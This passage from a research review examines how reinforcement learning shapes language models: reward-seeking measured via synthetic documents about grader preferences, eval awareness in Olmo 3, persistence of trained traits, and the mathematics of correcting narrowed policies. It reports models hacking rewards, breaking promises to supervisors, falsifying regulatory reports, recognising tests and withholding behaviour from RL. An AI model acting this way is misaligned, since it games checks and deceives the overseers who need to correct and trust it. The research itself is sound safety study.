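Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave as intended, for example if it considers hardcoding test answers but refrains because a grader would probably notice.

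A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader gets as much reward as a model that shares its developers' aims, so training doesn't favour either one, and good behaviour can hide reward-seeking. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader by finetuning two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies write in the style they associate with the grader, the model is reward-seeking by this measure.

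The conflict between authorities matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

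They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferred style grew during the run, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main evaluations.

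The broken-promise test also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. In the synthetic documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other preferred finished tasks.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards finished tasks | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
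|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened similarly in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

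Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as a later model absorbing the documents better, and found none that adequately explained the rise. However, the finding comes from a single RL run, and their very high statistical confidence accounts for noise in sampling responses but not for variation between runs.

They also measured models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points for the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original. Training that rewards cheating can increase reward-seeking, though the amount varies a lot between models.

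A broad mix of tasks may favour reward-seeking over narrower tricks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL can compensate for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. For illustration, suppose each training environment has its own trick, which the policy uses in 1% of its responses, while reasoning about the grader works in every environment but appears in only 0.01% of responses. Training reinforces each trick in one environment, but it reinforces reasoning about the grader in all of them. With more than 100 environments, the total push on reasoning about the grader is larger than the push on any single trick. If that reasoning started out ten times rarer, this would take more than 1,000 environments.

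In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3 during a course, using the published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. So RLVR doesn't always increase reward-seeking, at least by this measure. The o3 run may have been longer or more varied, and Olmo's RLVR followed SFT and DPO, which could have changed how the model responded to RLVR. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences.

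RLVR did change another safety-related trait in Olmo 3, how often the models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Models that recognise tests can look safer in them than they are. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found such remarks in about 1% of responses during pretraining. SFT increased them substantially, DPO nearly eliminated them, and RLVR increased them again. About three more weeks of RLVR on the same data roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter model.

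### Good behaviour that survives pressure

RL can also make desirable traits more persistent. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one trained on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points.

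The improvement depended on the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations when they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. Refusals account for some of the change, since the model trained with the original reward refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But it still scored higher than the ordinary model on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only prompts that both models answered.

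On five health evaluations, a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The same prompt lowered the average score of the model trained on beneficial traits only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser improved both models' scores by about the same amount.

Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the training selectively reduced steerability towards harm. Prompting the model to act as a careful adviser is a weak test of this, because training had already rewarded that behaviour. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, narrowed models had trouble adopting the view opposite to the one they were trained on, and a model with that problem would also pass this test. A role unrelated to either harm or careful advice would be more informative. The model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before,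 which is some evidence against a general loss of steerability.

They also finetuned models to give bad medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations. The table shows how much each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
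| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the one trained on beneficial traits. Unlike the prompting test, this comparison used a model from before RL as the baseline, so it can't show that the beneficial rewards caused the resistance. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might entrench behaviour.

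*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the core results, including the resistance to harmful prompts, on GPT-OSS-20B with open data and 100 steps of GRPO. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

If RL in general entrenches behaviour, it would protect bad traits as well as good ones, which is why Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesirable personas. A reward-seeking model could resist later correction as much as a truthful model resists training to be untruthful, but nobody has yet run the equivalent finetuning test on reward-seeking.

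Few studies of traits have measured entropy, so whether entropy collapse causes this persistence remains untested. As with the geometry routes, a trait can become fixed with little change in entropy, and responses with and without the trait can both remain common after entropy collapses.

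## How does narrowing reduce the feedback available to correct a model later?

RL corrects a model by comparing its responses with one another, so it can correct little when a policy nearly always responds in the same way. A better behaviour that has become rare may never appear in training. Even if it does, RL can take a long time to make it common again. The mathematics behind this argument is solid, and small experiments support it. There is less evidence from language models that RL itself has narrowed, and the likely effects on human feedback and testing are mostly inferred. Developers can also correct a model with material it didn't sample, although every way of doing so has drawbacks.

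### Groups with nothing to compare

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in routes A and B of the geometry example and starts rewarding only route C. GRPO can reinforce C only when a group contains both C and a route that fails. If the policy takes C with probability $p$, at least one of $G$ rollouts uses it with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also calculates how many rollouts a policy must write, on average, before it has produced at least one success and one failure:

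$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

| Probability of the better behaviour | Groups of eight that contain it | Average rollouts until both kinds appear |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 20 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000 |

When C is missing, all eight rollouts get zero reward, so the group produces no gradient. This happens even if the responses differ, because eight different failed proofs get the same rewards as eight copies of one.

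Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, a group of $G$ answers is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. They applied this formula to the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no gradient. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%. Bay and Yearick say that 11% would stay silent at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. The 11% figure is probably too high, since a model that fails 64 times may still succeed once in 500 attempts.

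Silent groups also occur in real training. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to judge image quality and found that 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or about 16%, were silent. The share can grow during training, and *DAPO* reports a steady rise in prompts that the policy always answers correctly. It also reports that entropy collapse left the responses in some groups nearly identical.

Many groups that give no training signal are harmless. If the policy solves a problem every time and the developer is satisfied with the solutions, it has nothing more to learn from that problem. These groups become a problem when the developer wants a behaviour that the old reward didn't favour and the policy has almost stopped producing it.

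DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. In *MR-IQA-2*, the same step brought a small improvement but required 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per epoch. Discarding also does little for the behaviours that most need improvement. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard prompts are the most likely to be discarded when the group size is fixed, and it gives them more samples instead.

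*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection. It proves that on prompts with a success rate below 50%, discarding silent groups strengthens the average push against wrong responses more than the average push towards correct ones. At a success rate of 1% and with groups of eight, the push against wrong responses would grow by a factor of about 15, while the push towards correct ones would barely change. But discarding doesn't change the advantages in the groups that remain, so the effect is less serious than it sounds. A lone success among eight rollouts still gets an advantage of +2.65, which exactly balances the combined negative advantages of the seven failures.

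Group size matters more for behaviours that apply to fewer prompts. A general habit, such as admitting uncertainty, can appear on any prompt. At a probability of 0.1%, it would appear about once in a batch of 1,024 rollouts, and learning it on one prompt could spread it to others. A method that suits only one problem has far fewer chances to appear. If training visits that problem ten times with groups of eight, a method with a probability of 0.1% has a 92% chance of never being sampled.

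### How long recovery takes

Sampling is only part of the delay. Even with exact gradients, which no language model training has, a policy gradient moves slowly away from a behaviour that dominates. Take a policy with two options, where the better one earns 1 and the other earns 0. The better option has probability $p$ and advantage $1-p$, and the other has advantage $-p$. Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to probability times advantage, so the better option's logit rises at a rate of $\eta\,p(1-p)$ and the other's falls at the same rate. Under softmax, $p$ changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate at which the gap between the logits grows, which gives

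$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Integrating from a starting probability $p_0$ up to one half gives the recovery time:

$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\,p_0}$$

The approximation holds when $p_0$ is small. A behaviour that starts ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to recover.

Natural policy gradient, which drops the factor of probability, gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a short derivation. With two options,

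$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p), \qquad T = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

The table gives both times in units of $1/\eta$. The two methods would use different learning rates in practice, so the growth down each column matters more than the comparison across a row.

| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |
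| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 |

These times assume a reward gap of 1. A gap of 0.1 would make every entry ten times longer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up recovery somewhat. With groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's formula gives an average update toward a rare success of about $2.6p$ instead of $p$. The update is still proportional to $p$, so recovery from a probability ten times lower still takes ten times as long.

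A competing behaviour that is nearly as good can cause much longer delays. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran exact policy gradient on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst option started with a probability of 94% in both runs. When the best option started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within about 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy settled near the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

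The same delay appears when the reward changes after training, which is closer to a developer's situation when correcting a model. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) tested a learner in matching pennies against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner received the payoff for every choice, including those it didn't make, so it did not need to sample a choice to learn its value. After the switch, policy gradient was still slow to adopt tails because it had already made tails improbable. With a useless third choice added, policy gradient's losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. Those losses stayed constant under Hedge, an algorithm without the probability factor.

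Natural gradient wouldn't remove the whole problem for a language model. Its logarithmic recovery time assumes access to the value of options the learner hasn't tried. When actions are sampled, the update has to give rare samples extra weight. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes it noisier than an ordinary policy gradient update. The rare option also still has to be sampled before the learner can learn from it.

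Penalising the common behaviour directly does little to shorten the wait for a rare success. PPO can apply such a penalty, because all eight rollouts can get a negative advantage if they do worse than its value network predicted. But *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the size of an update depends on how improbable the sampled action was, so penalising an almost certain choice has little effect. Suppose one option has a probability of 99.9%, the other 0.1%, and both advantages have size 1. With learning rate η, one sample of the rare option changes the logits by about 1.41η, compared with about 0.0014η for the common option. Since a single rare success produces such a large update, most of the delay in real training probably comes from waiting for one.

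### Evidence from training runs

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version of the result for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If the rewards for a prompt barely vary under the policy, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, however low the average reward. They warned that this could happen when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour, because the only responses the model has a noticeable chance of producing may be about equally bad.

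They then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by current standards. Three datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low on average and barely varied. RL raised the reward less on those prompts than on others, and it fell further behind SFT on datasets where such prompts were common.

Poor sampling could have caused the same pattern, so Razin and colleagues built classification tasks small enough to compute the exact gradient. They trained each model to divide its probability among several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded a label from outside that set. RL failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, but it did so easily when the rewarded label came from the original set. SFT learned both kinds of example quickly.

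This is the closest thing to a controlled test of correcting a narrowed model. It shows that low probability slows RL even when sampling isn't the obstacle. But the models were small classifiers, and supervised training, not RL, had narrowed them.

For a simple linear model, Razin and colleagues also proved that RL takes time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward. SFT takes time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. With rewards of 1 and −1, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, so the RL bound is proportional to $1/p$ when $p$ is small, as in the calculation with two options.

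Petrenko and colleagues also say in the same paper that language models rarely produce near-deterministic distributions, which is an objection to this argument. Their claim is true of long responses, which can have high sequence entropy even when token entropy is low. But RL can't use that variety if every version earns the same reward. Near-certainty is also common at individual positions. In their own runs, 30–40% of tokens had a probability so close to 1 that the software rounded the difference to zero. Most of these tokens were formatting or programming syntax, which people are unlikely to want to correct.

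The most direct evidence from RL-trained language models comes from Petrenko and colleagues' two-task experiment. Qwen-3-8B policies first trained with GRPO on either mathematics or AppWorld learned the other task poorly. The table compares the algorithms at their best checkpoints after the first task, with results averaged over three runs.

| After training on the first task | GRPO | DAPO | REPO-R |
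|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: change in entropy | −47% | +158% | +91% |
| Mathematics: accuracy on AIME 2024 | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| AppWorld: change in entropy | −64% | +40% | −9% |
| AppWorld: standard test tasks solved | 46% | 51% | 49% |

After mathematics training, the three kinds of policy had almost the same accuracy but very different entropies. Someone choosing by test score would have had no reason to expect the GRPO policy to be worse at learning tool use. Petrenko and colleagues report the tool-use results as learning curves, and attribute GRPO's poor results to a lost ability to explore.

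The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the starting point from that of the algorithm. Each policy seems to have kept its own algorithm in the second stage, and GRPO did worse than DAPO on AppWorld even when starting from the original model. A cleaner test would train all three starting points with one algorithm. The experiment also measured how well policies learn something new, which may be easier or harder than undoing something that training has reinforced.

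### Human feedback and testing

In RLHF, a reward model rarely gives every response in a group exactly the same score, so few groups provide no training signal. Narrowing could instead make the signal noisy. Suppose eight near-identical responses get scores that differ by 0.001, four slightly higher and four slightly lower. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four responses were right and four wrong. If the small differences are errors in the reward model, the policy trains on those errors as strongly as it would on real differences in quality, whereas without the division the update would be tiny.

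Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how the spread of a reward model's scores affects learning. They trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave them nearly equal scores raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models with a wider spread. They also proved that the same reward model can spread its scores widely on one policy's responses but hardly at all on another's. A reward model that worked well before a policy narrowed could therefore improve it only slowly afterwards, though the experiments didn't test a policy at both stages.

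New human comparisons might not fix this. People can express a preference about a trait only if one response in the pair has it and the other doesn't. If a share $q$ of responses has the trait, two random responses differ in this way with probability $2q(1-q)$. The table shows how many such pairs a developer could expect from 10,000 comparisons.

| Responses with the trait | Pairs that differ in it, out of 10,000 |
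|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 950 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 2 |

The other pairs can still teach the preference model about other traits. The count follows from the probabilities, but its effect on a finished preference model is an inference. A later result from Razin and colleagues gives that inference some indirect support. When they trained reward models on pairs sampled from the policy itself instead of from other models, accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 59% to 66%, and the variance of the scores doubled. Pairs from the current policy are therefore valuable, and narrowing makes the responses in those pairs more alike.

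Tests that sample a model's responses have the same weakness. A behaviour with probability $p$ is absent from all $n$ samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test with 1,000 samples would miss a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time in about 37% of cases, and one that occurs 0.01% of the time in about 90% of cases. Over a million responses, the model would show the rarer behaviour about 100 times. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If some unusual request triggers the behaviour, its average rate does little to predict when it will occur.

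If a harmful behaviour falls from 5% to 0.01%, that is mostly good, because the behaviour happens 500 times less often. But RL then has few examples left to penalise. In the calculation with two options, halving the probability of the worse one takes about 50 units of time when it starts at 1% and about 500 when it starts at 0.1%, so each further halving takes twice as long as the one before.

A model can stop sampling a behaviour that is still easy to bring back. When Zhou and Li gave their late Countdown model openings it no longer sampled, it continued them into useful solutions to arithmetic puzzles. Sampled tests may miss harmful behaviours in the same way after RL, but this is an inference. Behaviour can also be missing from a model's samples for other reasons. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold behaviour from RL.

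### Correcting a model without relying on its samples

The argument so far applies to correction that starts from the narrowed policy's own responses, which demonstrations don't require. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated response however rare it is, so recovery time grows only logarithmically as that response gets rarer. In the example with two options, raising the better one from 0.01% to 50% would take about 5 units of time with SFT and 5,009 with policy gradient.

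Razin and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast in practice. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. SFT on 1% of the labelled examples, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough for later RL to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. This makes sense if demonstrations only have to make the behaviour common enough for RL to find, since a behaviour with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample already appears in a third of groups.

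Demonstrations require someone who can produce the better behaviour, whereas RL requires only a person or program that can recognise it. SFT on narrow data can also reduce variety, as it did in Olmo 3, though a later round on broader data restored a median of 40% of what that model had lost. The old behaviour may also remain after training on demonstrations, as the beneficial traits in OpenAI's experiment persisted after finetuning on bad medical advice.

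Another model can write the demonstrations if it already has the desired behaviour. This kind of distillation raised pass@k in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, so it may restore methods that the narrowed policy no longer samples. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes and its usual way of answering. A teacher trained with similar RL may lack the same rare methods.

A developer can keep sampling from the policy but change the prompts to get more useful samples. If an instruction raises a behaviour's frequency from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight samples that contain it rises from 0.8% to 57%. The developer then has to get the behaviour to appear without the instruction, for example by training on the good responses with the instruction removed. This works only if the model still responds to such instructions. The late Countdown model barely responded to them, and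 writing openings for it required knowing which ones were missing.

Adding prompts from other fields can help when the policy has overfitted to a few examples. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* selects common-sense questions partly by how close the policy's success rate is to 50%, where a group of sampled answers is least likely to be all correct or all wrong and so provide no training signal. The added questions slowed the fall of entropy in the target field, but it stayed well below the entropy on the common-sense questions. Mixed prompts preserve general variety but don't target any particular lost behaviour.

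A higher sampling temperature can make rare routes more common again, but it also makes wrong tokens more likely. With the narrowed route probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, a temperature of 2 would raise route C from 0.5% to 6%, slightly more than it had before RL. But the temperature applies to every token. Suppose the right token at some position has a probability of 99.9%, and a thousand wrong ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the policy would pick a wrong token half the time, and a long response contains many such positions. In the NarrativeQA experiment, temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 lowered the training reward from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. An entropy bonus didn't help at any of the three strengths tested. Smaller increases in temperature can still be useful, as they were in *Scaling Up RL*, but they recover less of what the policy has lost.

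Developers can also restart from a checkpoint saved before the narrowing, which restores the old probabilities but means repeating any useful training that came later. Blending the old and new weights is a compromise, and it recovered some lost Countdown solutions without reducing accuracy. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) saves old responses instead of old weights. When every new rollout for a prompt fails, it replaces one with a correct response from earlier in training, if there is one, so that the group again has both correct and incorrect responses to compare.

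Training on old responses can restore only behaviour that the policy once produced and someone saved. These responses are also off-policy, which can weaken their effect, because GRPO scales each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the probability of the token that begins route C has fallen from 5% to 0.01%, the ratio is 0.002, and the update is 500 times weaker than the advantage alone would make it. A developer can leave out the ratio, but the update on that response then works much like SFT on a demonstration and has similar drawbacks.
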